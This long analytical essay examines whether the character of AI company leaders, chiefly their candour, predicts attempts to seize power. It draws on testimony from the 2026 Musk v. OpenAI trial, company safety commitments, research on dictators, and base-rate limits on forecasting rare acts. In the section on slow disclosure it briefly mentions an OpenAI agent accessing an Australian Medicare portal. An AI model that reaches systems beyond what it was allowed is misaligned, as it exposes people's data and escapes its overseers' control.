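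A journalist can often establish that a chief executive dismissed managers who had objected to a decision. It is harder to show that he dismissed them because they objected, since he may have already planned to close their department. Even if he was punishing them, one episode can't show that he is unusually entitled, because other chief executives might have done the same and he might tolerate criticism on every other subject.

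People often move from describing behaviour to rating traits without noticing. Lesaca (2026), in *The Goldwater Rule and the cost of psychiatric silence*, proposes keeping the ban on remote diagnosis but letting psychiatrists comment on well-documented behaviour, preferably in panels and with a statement that they haven't examined the person. This is a sensible compromise, but one of his examples of acceptable comment, identifying "persistent patterns of severe impulsivity", already rates a trait, because "severe" implies a comparison with other people.

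A diagnosis also requires distress or impairment. Dekleva, citing Frances, thinks most leaders probably show neither. A leader can still be extremely entitled without having a disorder, and having one doesn't necessarily make a leader dangerous.

Lee has argued that she assessed Trump's "dangerousness" rather than diagnosing him. An assessment of dangerousness is a forecast, and checking it requires knowing how often people who made similar forecasts were right. Confirming past behaviour or measuring a trait is not enough.

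## What does the public record show about the candour of AI company leaders?

Outsiders can establish how an executive behaved more easily than they can rate his traits. Candour means telling people the truth about what they need to know, including things they won't like. This behaviour bears directly on power because a board can't restrain a chief executive if it doesn't know what he is doing.

There is much more public evidence about leaders' candour at OpenAI than at its rivals, mainly because Elon Musk sued the company and the case went to trial in April 2026.

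### Which evidence deserves the most weight?

| Kind of evidence | Why it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from the time, such as emails and private notes | The writer didn't know how the dispute would turn out | Lawyers choose which ones to show, and a note may record a passing mood |
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and the other side can ask questions | Witnesses forget, hold grudges and have money at stake |
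| Named accounts outside court | The speaker risks his reputation, and others can reply | Nobody cross-examines him |
| Anonymous accounts | People may reveal what they would be afraid to say openly | Readers can't judge the speaker's motives |

This order is only a rough guide. A newspaper interview that describes one false statement, when the person made it and who heard it is often stronger evidence than a sworn opinion that the person is a liar, because other people can check those details.

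Most people also know the testimony only through press reports, which can be wrong. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recalled that Musk was "creating chaos" among executives. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said this about Sam Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better.

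### The board dismisses Altman and takes him back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board gave no examples. Its four remaining members were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

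Seetharaman of Reuters reports that much of the company then threatened to leave, and that the vast majority of employees signed a letter asking for Altman's return. Microsoft made plans to hire him and his colleagues. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. The letter is good evidence that employees wanted Altman to lead, but only weak evidence of his candour with the directors. Most employees had never seen what he told the board, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed.

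In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They concluded that the old board's statement accurately described its reasons, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, or what the company told investors and customers. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The lawyers concluded that the old board was entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

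Altman's critics and supporters can both read too much into WilmerHale's review. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors dismissed him because they thought he wasn't candid, but not that they were right. Conduct can also fall well short of honest without obliging a board to dismiss someone. The summary includes no finding on whether any particular statement by Altman was false. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, said the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). OpenAI did not release the full report, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

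### What his former colleagues said under oath

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's mission as a nonprofit. He asked the court to remove both men from their positions and direct about $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. His lawyers spent much of the trial questioning Altman's honesty, which OpenAI's lead lawyer called "character assassination".

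| Witness | Testimony about Altman | The witness's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever | A "consistent pattern of lying"; he set executives against each other | Voted to dismiss him, then to reinstate him; has since founded an AI company, but owns about $7 billion of OpenAI |
| Murati | He told one person one thing and another the opposite; asked if he was honest, she said "Not always" | Has founded her own AI company; wanted him to stay as chief executive |
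| Toner | A pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight | Voted to dismiss him and lost her seat |
| McCauley | Repeated crises arose from his behaviour, and directors doubted what he told them | Voted to dismiss him and lost her seat |
| Joshua Achiam | Honest with him in all their direct dealings | An OpenAI official |
| Taylor | Forthright about his conflicts of interest | OpenAI's chairman, who joined after the crisis |

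Altman disagreed with the witnesses who called him dishonest. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman replied, "I do not think so" (Hairsine, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, 2026). He also said there had been misunderstandings with the board but that he "was not trying to deceive" it, and he called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal". He said he didn't know about some of the specific accusations (Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

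Murati and Sutskever are probably the most credible of the critical witnesses. Murati wanted Altman to keep his job and pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they dismissed him, so she had less reason than they did to exaggerate his faults. Sutskever stood to lose a lot of money if his testimony damaged OpenAI. Toner and McCauley had reason to defend their decision to dismiss Altman, but their 2026 account matches what the board announced in 2023, before anyone sued.

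Molo cited statements by eight witnesses, including Musk, that Altman had misled or lied to people. Their agreement is weaker evidence if some of them learned about the same events from each other. Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence and wrote a 52-page document at the board's request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and in an earlier deposition he said that most of his screenshots had come from her. Toner said that Sutskever's concerns were a starting point for the board's decision. So some of what Sutskever and the directors believed came from Murati.

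In her most specific accusation, Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. This is more useful than general remarks about lying, because the lawyers in that department would know what they had decided. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Molo put what seems to be the same accusation to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. Molo said the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Schizer said that a board shouldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his opinion assumed that Molo's version was true.

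In a September 2022 memo for Altman that also became public, Murati complained of "constant panic" and of a company that talked about focus but tried to do everything at once. The memo was private and predates the crisis, so it is strong evidence that she already thought he managed badly, though the parts that reporters have quoted are not evidence that she already thought he lied.

Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" because the company released ChatGPT without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her testimony deserves some caution. The omission may also have been innocent, since OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't expect it to become so popular. Even so, directors could reasonably expect the chief executive to tell them about the release.

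Altman's statements about his own money are easier to check. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. In court he confirmed that he has no direct stake but has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the startup funder he used to run. He also has billions of dollars invested in companies that work with OpenAI. Altman said that he generally stays out of decisions where his interests might conflict, and Taylor testified that Altman had sent the board a note listing those interests. Altman's Senate answer left out his small indirect stake, but this is a minor omission compared with the accusations about the safety board.

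Taken together, this is fairly strong evidence that several senior people who worked closely with Altman stopped trusting what he told them. It is weaker evidence that he knowingly lied on any particular occasion, because much of it is general description and he denies it.

### A verdict about the calendar

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, the nine jurors decided that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims (Associated Press, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

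So neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman was honest. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that the judge said during the trial that the case would come down to "who the jurors are going to believe", but the deadline for suing let the jurors avoid most of that question. They still had to consider when Musk knew enough to sue. He had testified that he only concluded in late 2022 that his co-founders were betraying their promise. The jurors may have disbelieved him or thought he should have worked it out sooner.

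### Musk and the fight over who would control OpenAI

OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit partly because they didn't want Google to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task. By 2017 they needed more money than donors would give and discussed setting up a for-profit company. They disagreed about how much of it Musk should control.

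Altman testified that Musk first suggested 90% of the shares for himself and later asked for less, but always wanted a majority. Musk said he needed control only at the start, but he was unwilling to commit to that in a contract. Altman doubted that Musk would ever give up control, because he had seen that leaders at other startups rarely did.

Musk agrees that he asked for a majority. He testified that "initial control would make sense" for someone who was providing almost all the money, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. He said his share would have shrunk quickly as investors joined. In his view, the co-founders went back on what they had agreed because they wanted as many shares as possible.

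Musk's explanation is plausible in theory. Suppose he had started with 90% and investors in each round had bought new shares amounting to a fifth of the company. His stake would have fallen to 72%, then 58%, then 46%, so he would have lost his majority in the third round.

The proposed board would have changed in a similar way. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes a board of 12 on which Musk would choose four directors and each of the other three founders would have one seat. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that he wanted four seats out of seven. Both descriptions could be accurate if five seats were to stay empty until investors arrived. Musk would then have chosen a majority of the first seven directors but only a third of the full board. But if Altman is right that Musk refused to put a limit in writing,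 the others would have had to trust him to give up his majority. He could have kept control by not raising more money, or by giving himself shares with extra votes, as he has at SpaceX.

The best evidence about this dispute is an email that Sutskever and Brockman sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017, which became public through the lawsuit. They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI, and that although he had said he didn't want such control, the negotiation had shown them how important it was to him. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and wrote that his stated reasons kept changing. They were trying to keep working with both men and had no lawsuit to win, so their doubts deserve more weight than anything Musk and Altman said about each other in court.

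Musk replied that this was the final straw and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, according to a court order published by FindLaw, a legal website. The next day Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

The most widely reported story about Musk comes from Altman, who testified that the co-founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. By Altman's account, Musk hadn't given it much thought but suggested that control might go to his children. Altman called this "hair-raising". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) overstates the testimony by reporting that, in Altman's telling, Musk wanted control to pass to his children. Altman described an offhand answer to a hypothetical question, and he was recalling it nine years later as Musk's opponent.

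Some evidence bears on Musk's own candour. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it announced that its donors had committed $1 billion. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) attributes that announcement to a proposal by Musk. OpenAI received about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. Musk wrote on X in 2023 that he had given $100 million. His complaint put the figure at more than $44 million in cash, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and he later testified that it was $38 million "in strict monetary terms". He explained that he had lost confidence in the team and had also contributed his ideas and reputation.

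Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026) reports that Musk also testified that he knew about the early for-profit discussions but that Altman had reassured him. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft press release announcing the for-profit subsidiary. Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. In 2022, after reports that Microsoft might invest more, Musk texted Altman that the situation was "a bait and switch". Altman replied "I agree this feels bad" and pointed out that Musk had declined OpenAI's offer of shares. It is hard to believe that Musk learned of the for-profit subsidiary only in 2022, but he could still have been surprised by how large it became.

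Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes private notes from late 2017 in which Brockman wrote that if they committed to the nonprofit and then converted it a few months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers took the notes out of context. The sentence suggests that Brockman saw a risk of deceiving Musk at the time, but it isn't a confession, because it is conditional and OpenAI didn't create its for-profit subsidiary until 2019.

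In February 2025, six months after Musk sued, a group led by xAI offered about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk said at the time that he wanted to return OpenAI to open-source, safety-focused work. Taylor found it odd that someone suing to protect a nonprofit would try to buy it with a group of for-profit investors. On the stand, Musk was candid even though it didn't help his case, admitting that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI has this problem too.

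### Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

No trial has examined how Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis treats his colleagues, so most of the evidence about them concerns their companies' public commitments.

Anthropic's best-known commitment was a promise to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It removed this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. That may well be true, but it was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise in 2023. The change is a reason to give less weight to Amodei's promise not to bend to business pressure, which he made when the company listed its shares in November. It isn't evidence that he deceived anyone,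 because Anthropic announced the change openly.

Anthropic has kept other commitments even when this put it at some disadvantage. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that its policy required them. In early 2026 it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

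The best document on Amodei's own candour is a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He told employees that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states even though this would probably enrich dictators, and that he wasn't happy about it. He also expected people to call the company hypocritical. He was frank with his employees about an unflattering decision that he hadn't disclosed to the public.

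Sutskever confirmed in the lawsuit that after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Reuters reported in November 2023, citing unnamed people, that Amodei had turned the idea down. If so, he passed up a chance to lead both companies, but he may have thought the merger impractical.

Hassabis has said that when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition. Like Amodei, he gave his reasons in public, and both men essentially argued that competition had made an earlier promise too hard to keep. In 2017 Musk and his co-founders, who were competing with Hassabis, worried that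 he might become an AGI dictator, but their worry is not evidence of anything he did.

Mark Zuckerberg has faced far more questioning under oath, mostly about social media. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer reminded him that he had told Congress in 2024 that Meta didn't give its teams the goal of maximising time spent on its apps. The lawyer then showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg had set targets for increasing that time. According to Reuters, Zuckerberg replied that the company had since changed its approach, and he strongly disagreed that his testimony had been inaccurate. The emails don't necessarily contradict his testimony, since he could have been describing the company as it was in 2024.

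Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that company executives had lied to employees, shareholders and Congress about their dealings with the Chinese government. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". Zuckerberg promised in 2024 to keep releasing AI models that anyone could download, and wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about which ones it released. He had already said in an April 2024 interview that he wouldn't release a model if doing so seemed irresponsible, so he did not clearly break his promise.

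### When a company is slow to tell people

Companies can also be secretive without their leaders lying. OpenAI, for example, delayed telling Australia that one of the company's agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In 2025 about 60 British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety commitment because it had released a model weeks before publishing details of its testing. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

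Both cases matter to governments, which need to hear about dangerous incidents quickly. But security staff may take days to work out what happened, and lawyers often want to approve every sentence of a disclosure. To treat the Medicare delay as evidence about Altman's candour, we would need to know when he learned of the access and whether he asked anyone to wait. A leader is still responsible for a company that keeps disclosing incidents late, even if he never lied.

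### Why OpenAI looks worse on paper

In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath. Musk's lawyers were looking for proof that Altman was dishonest and OpenAI's for proof that Musk wanted control, while nobody was searching Anthropic's messages for evidence against Amodei.

As with the SEC's fraud cases, closer scrutiny uncovers more misconduct even when people behave the same way. So we can't use this evidence to rank the five leaders by honesty, and the shorter list of accusations against Amodei and Hassabis is only weak evidence that they are more honest.

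Public attention further distorts the picture of leaders' candour. Altman's texts with Murati during his dismissal "became meme fodder" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the most famous exchange, he asks whether things are going well or badly and she replies "Sam this is very bad", which reveals nothing about his honesty.

Agreements that stop former employees from criticising a company also hide evidence. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back departing employees' shares if they refused to sign one. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the terms, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them. Two months later Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance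 agreements had also banned criticism, and said the company would not enforce those clauses.

### Would a dishonest leader be more likely to seize power?

A leader planning a power grab would almost certainly have to deceive people, since his board, his employees and the government would try to stop him if they knew. But people deceive colleagues for many reasons. Telling two executives opposite things, as Murati described, could be a way to play them off against each other, or the habit of someone who hates to disappoint the person he is talking to.

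Openness about wanting power isn't reassuring either. Musk told his OpenAI co-founders directly that he wanted a majority of the company, which alarmed them because of what they hoped to build. Many investors who provide most of a startup's money ask for control of it, but few of those startups are trying to create something that their own founders think could make one person a dictator.

Evidence about control and oversight is more relevant to the risk of a power grab than evidence about lying. Toner's claim that Altman resisted the board's oversight matters more than whether he exaggerated in a meeting, and Musk's reported refusal to sign a limit on his control matters more than how much he donated. But both could have ordinary explanations. Altman may have thought the directors were inexperienced, and Musk may have thought a contract would scare off investors.

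Poor candour makes a power grab easier to hide, whether or not it is a sign that the leader wants one. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Directors in that position might not notice if a chief executive began to use the company's models for his own ends, unless they had their own sources of information, such as employees who report to them directly or external evaluators working inside the company.

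## What were people who seized power like?

No leader of a frontier AI company is known to have tried to take over a state, so evidence about the kind of person who does has to come from dictators and coup leaders. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had very high levels of dark traits, and that these traits help explain the harm they did.

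### The case from biography

Althaus and Baumann's evidence comes mostly from biographies and from Betty Glad's paper *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002). Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered that victims' loved ones watch. Mao also gave detailed instructions for torture, and one biography claims he enjoyed watching it. After the plot to kill him in 1944, Hitler had conspirators hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler "loved the film". All three spent heavily on personality cults, which Althaus and Baumann treat as a sign of narcissism.

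Some of this evidence is much better than the rest. Stalin's signature survives on lists of people to be shot. But the claim that Mao took pleasure in torture comes from Chang and Halliday's *Mao: The Unknown Story*, which many China scholars have criticised for its use of sources. Speer's testimony is also weaker evidence, because he spent decades after the war trying to distance himself from Hitler. A personality cult also has a practical use, since it makes opposition harder to organise.

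The three men also gained power in different ways. Hitler failed in a coup attempt in 1923, took office legally ten years later, and then dismantled the limits on his power. Stalin rose through a party that already ruled, and Mao won a civil war.

Althaus and Baumann argue that personality mattered by comparing rulers in similar systems. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats who they think ruled relatively well, such as Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. They accept that extremist ideologies have probably affected history more than any leader's personality. Political instability, they add, can both cause dictatorship and favour ruthless people, because anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage.

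A more serious difficulty, which Althaus and Baumann mention in a footnote, is that historians and journalists probably notice dark traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm. If a biographer calls a ruler callous because millions starved under him, callousness and famine will appear linked whatever the ruler was really like. People who didn't yet know the outcome often judged these men differently. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann use these examples to argue that malevolence is hard to detect, but the examples also suggest that later judgments depend heavily on hindsight.

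### Cruel rulers or cruel systems?

One online commenter on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* argued that institutions explain dictators' behaviour better than personality does. On this view, a dictator stays in power by rewarding a small group of generals or officials, and he uses violence when it helps him keep power.

The commenter's main example was torture, which is more common in dictatorships that allow several parties than in those that ban opposition. A government that allows some dissent has to enforce a boundary between legal and illegal dissent, and torture is one way to do it. If torture mainly satisfied sadistic rulers, we might expect it to be more common where opposition is banned. Someone replied that the data covered only 1985 to 1996, long after Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and that the difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations. Personality could therefore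 easily matter too.

The commenter also pointed out that many dictators purge their officers or split their armed forces into rival units to prevent coups. A ruler might kill his generals because he has good reason to fear them. The commenter accepted that this can't explain why he would kill peasants who could never overthrow him. Someone else argued that character still matters in purges, because many people would step down or flee rather than kill to keep power.

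Even the willingness to kill may be partly learned. The commenter imagined a country whose first dictator refuses to kill his rivals and dies as a result. The third or fourth dictator is then either someone who was always willing to kill or someone who has seen what happens to rulers who aren't. By the commenter's count, Saddam Hussein was the fifth Iraqi leader to take power by coup within 21 years.

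### What happens when experts rate dictators?

Questionnaires can make such judgments more systematic. In *Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007), five academic historians of Hitler completed a personality disorder inventory about him. Coolidge and Segal did a similar study of Saddam Hussein with 11 Iraqis who had lived under his rule. Raters scored both men very high on narcissistic, antisocial, paranoid and sadistic traits. But the raters knew what each man had done, so their answers to an item about cruelty, for example, partly reflected their knowledge of his crimes. Neither group rated a ruler with a better reputation for comparison.

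*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) did have a comparison group. It used ratings of 157 candidates in 81 national elections between June 2016 and July 2019. More than 1,800 scholars took part, about six per candidate, and scored each dark trait from 0 to 4 using two short statements, such as that the candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive".

Nai and Toros then picked out 14 right-wing politicians whom observers often describe as autocrats. The label is contested. Donald Trump, one of the 14, said in 2025 that he was not a dictator.

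| Trait | Average for the 14 "autocrats" | Average for the other 143 | Reported gap, in standard deviations | Gap corrected for group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.51 | 0.9 |

The last column gives recalculated gaps. Nai and Toros used a formula for groups of equal size, which understates the gaps when one group has 14 people and the other has 143. On the corrected figure, the average "autocrat" was rated higher in psychopathy than about 88% of the other candidates. When only right-wing candidates are compared, the gaps shrink to about 0.75 for psychopathy, 0.7 for narcissism and 0.6 for Machiavellianism.

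These differences are large, but they could be inflated. The scholars didn't classify anyone as an autocrat, which Nai and Toros present as a safeguard, but the scholars had presumably seen much of the news coverage that gave the 14 their reputations. They may also have rated a general impression more than separate traits. More than half of the variation across the eight traits fell along a single dimension, with the dark traits at one end and agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at the other.

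Another problem is that Nai and Toros limited the 14 to politicians who had gained national power, leaving out some well-known far-right leaders who hadn't. Many of the other 143 candidates had lost. In a related study of 122 candidates, Nai (2019) found that those rated higher in psychopathy did better in elections. So part of the gap may reflect differences between winners and losers rather than between autocrats and other politicians.

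Politicians without a reputation for autocracy can also have high dark scores. *The personality of populists* (Nai and Martínez i Coma, 2019) compared 33 populists with 119 mainstream candidates and found that the populists scored higher on all three dark traits. However, scholars may give high scores to anyone who campaigns by insulting opponents.

All 14 came to power through elections and were accused of weakening democracy, so these ratings are only indirect evidence about people who overthrow governments.

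### The people missing from the sample

The commenter who defended institutional explanations also observed that many leaders step down when they lose support, and that "those heroes do not become famous". Biographers are even less likely to write about people who could have seized power and never tried. A study of famous dictators therefore leaves out most of the people needed for comparison.

Suppose an imaginary group of countries has 10,000 senior officers, and someone has measured their dark traits before any of them attempts a coup.

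| Invented counts | High in dark traits | Everyone else | Share high in dark traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All senior officers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Led a coup attempt | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Succeeded | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Only 2% of the officers high in dark traits ever led an attempt to seize power, and only 1.5% succeeded. A historian who studied only the 20 successful usurpers would find that 75% were high in these traits, and could easily overestimate how dangerous such officers are. To judge a living person, we need the share of people with the traits who try to seize power. Biographies of dictators can't provide that share because they leave out the people with the traits who never tried.

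Studying only winners also exaggerates how much dark traits make people try to seize power. In the table, officers high in dark traits were six times as likely as the others to lead an attempt, but 27 times as likely to end up in power, because their attempts succeeded far more often. The historian would see only the 27-fold difference and might attribute all of it to a greater appetite for power.

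The top row matters too, because if 75% of all senior officers had been high in dark traits, the same finding about the usurpers would only show that they were like their colleagues.

The ratings of elected leaders show a similar pattern. If the psychopathy scores follow bell curves, about 7 of the 14 "autocrats" and about 17 of the other 143 candidates would score above the average for "autocrats". So most of the candidates with scores that high would not be "autocrats".

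Larger datasets don't solve the problem. *Why Leaders Fight* (Horowitz, Stam and Ellis, 2015) uses records of the backgrounds of more than 2,000 heads of state and government since 1875, including their childhood, education and military service. It finds that former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were more likely to take their countries into conflict. This is better evidence than three notorious men, but it covers only people who reached the top, records experiences instead of traits, and mainly explains wars between states.

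A good study would compare people who led coups with officers of the same rank and country who stayed loyal. It could include failed coups, since *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts, of which only 227 succeeded. The hard part would be finding evidence of each officer's character from before the attempt. Later accounts are less reliable, because a failed plotter's former colleagues have good reason to say they never trusted him.

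### What coup researchers look at instead

Political scientists who study coups mostly try to predict them from circumstances. *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that coups were much more likely in poor countries and in countries that had recently had one.

The organisation of the armed forces also affects the risk of a coup. Some rulers create presidential guards or armed police outside the army's command, so that no single force can take the capital unopposed. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that such forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed. But creating a new one can provoke an attempt, because army officers resent the competition.

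Personality could still matter despite these findings. They predict where and when coups happen, while a trait might help predict who leads them. All the colonels in a poor country face the same national poverty, but few of them plot coups. Those few may be unusually ruthless or ambitious, or they may be the ones who command troops near the presidential palace. Coup researchers have data on a country's income for almost any year, but they don't have personality test results for its colonels.

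Still, the findings limit how much personality can explain by itself. Rich, stable democracies presumably have some callous and grandiose generals, yet successful military coups in them are extremely rare. Either these generals don't want to rule, or they can see that they would fail. If only the likelihood of failure holds them back, a change in circumstances could matter a great deal.

### Seizing power and using it

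Dark traits could affect whether someone tries to take power, how they rule afterwards, or both. The evidence is better for how they rule.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is good evidence that the leader had affected it. Growth did change, mainly in autocracies, where few people could overrule the leader. This shows that individual autocrats affect growth, but it doesn't show that their dark traits are the reason, since rulers also differ in competence and beliefs.

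Research on American presidents is more directly about the trait. Althaus and Baumann cite Gallagher and Allen (2014), which found that presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Most of Althaus and Baumann's biographical evidence also concerns conduct in office, such as the orders about torture that Stalin gave when he was already in power.

The evidence about attempts to seize power is weaker. Althaus and Baumann cite surveys linking dark traits to support for political violence and to a greater stated intention to take part in it. But someone who says this in a questionnaire may not be willing to lead a coup, which could get them killed.

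People can also overthrow governments for reasons that have little to do with dark traits. In April 1974 a group of mostly junior Portuguese officers, tired of colonial wars they thought their country couldn't win, overthrew a decades-old dictatorship. Portugal held free elections a year later. Other plotters act because they expect to be purged, or because they believe a rival would be worse. None of these motives requires a wish for admiration or indifference to suffering, so a leader without dark traits might still seize power. His character would probably matter more afterward, when he had to decide how to treat his opponents and whether to give the power back.

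## Why do traits predict rare extreme acts poorly?

Even if dark traits make people more likely to seize power, a forecast that a particular leader will try, based on those traits, would usually be wrong. Very few leaders try, traits only weakly predict single acts, and the research on executives' traits covers people who had no chance to take over a state.

### Ten leaders out of 1,000

Imagine 1,000 leaders, 10 of whom would attempt to seize power. A psychologist has a test that identifies 70% of those 10 and correctly clears 80% of the other 990. These figures are invented.

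| | Would attempt it | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 7 | 198 | 205 |
| Cleared by the test | 3 | 792 | 795 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 7 of the 205 flagged leaders would attempt a coup, so the test's positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who would do it, is about 3.4%. That is more than three times the base rate of 1%, so the test provides some information. But accusing a flagged leader of planning a coup would be wrong about 28 times out of 29.

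Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, warned psychologists about this problem. They argued that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone. Someone who ignores the test and predicts that no leader will attempt a coup is right 990 times out of 1,000, while someone who follows it is right only 799 times. (This way of counting treats a missed coup as no worse than a false accusation, which few people would accept.)

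Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues confused the chance that a would-be usurper fails the test, here 70%, with the chance that someone who fails the test is a would-be usurper, here 3.4%, as *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* explains. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people tend to predict whatever outcome best resembles their impression of a case, with little regard for how common that outcome is. They may therefore expect a vain, ruthless founder surrounded by flatterers to become a dictator because he resembles one, even if only 3 in 100 such founders would ever try.

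A study can also hide the problem if usurpers are far more common in it than in the world. If someone gave the same test to 50 usurpers and 50 loyal officials, it would flag 35 of the usurpers and 10 of the officials. Usurpers would then make up 78% of the people flagged, even though the test is no better than before.

### How well can anyone predict violence?

Psychiatrists and prison services have tried for decades to predict who will be violent, with much better data than anyone has on coups. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people in 13 countries. The tools for predicting violence rated 92% of people who later became violent as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not. In the typical sample, 41% of those rated moderate or high risk later became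 violent.

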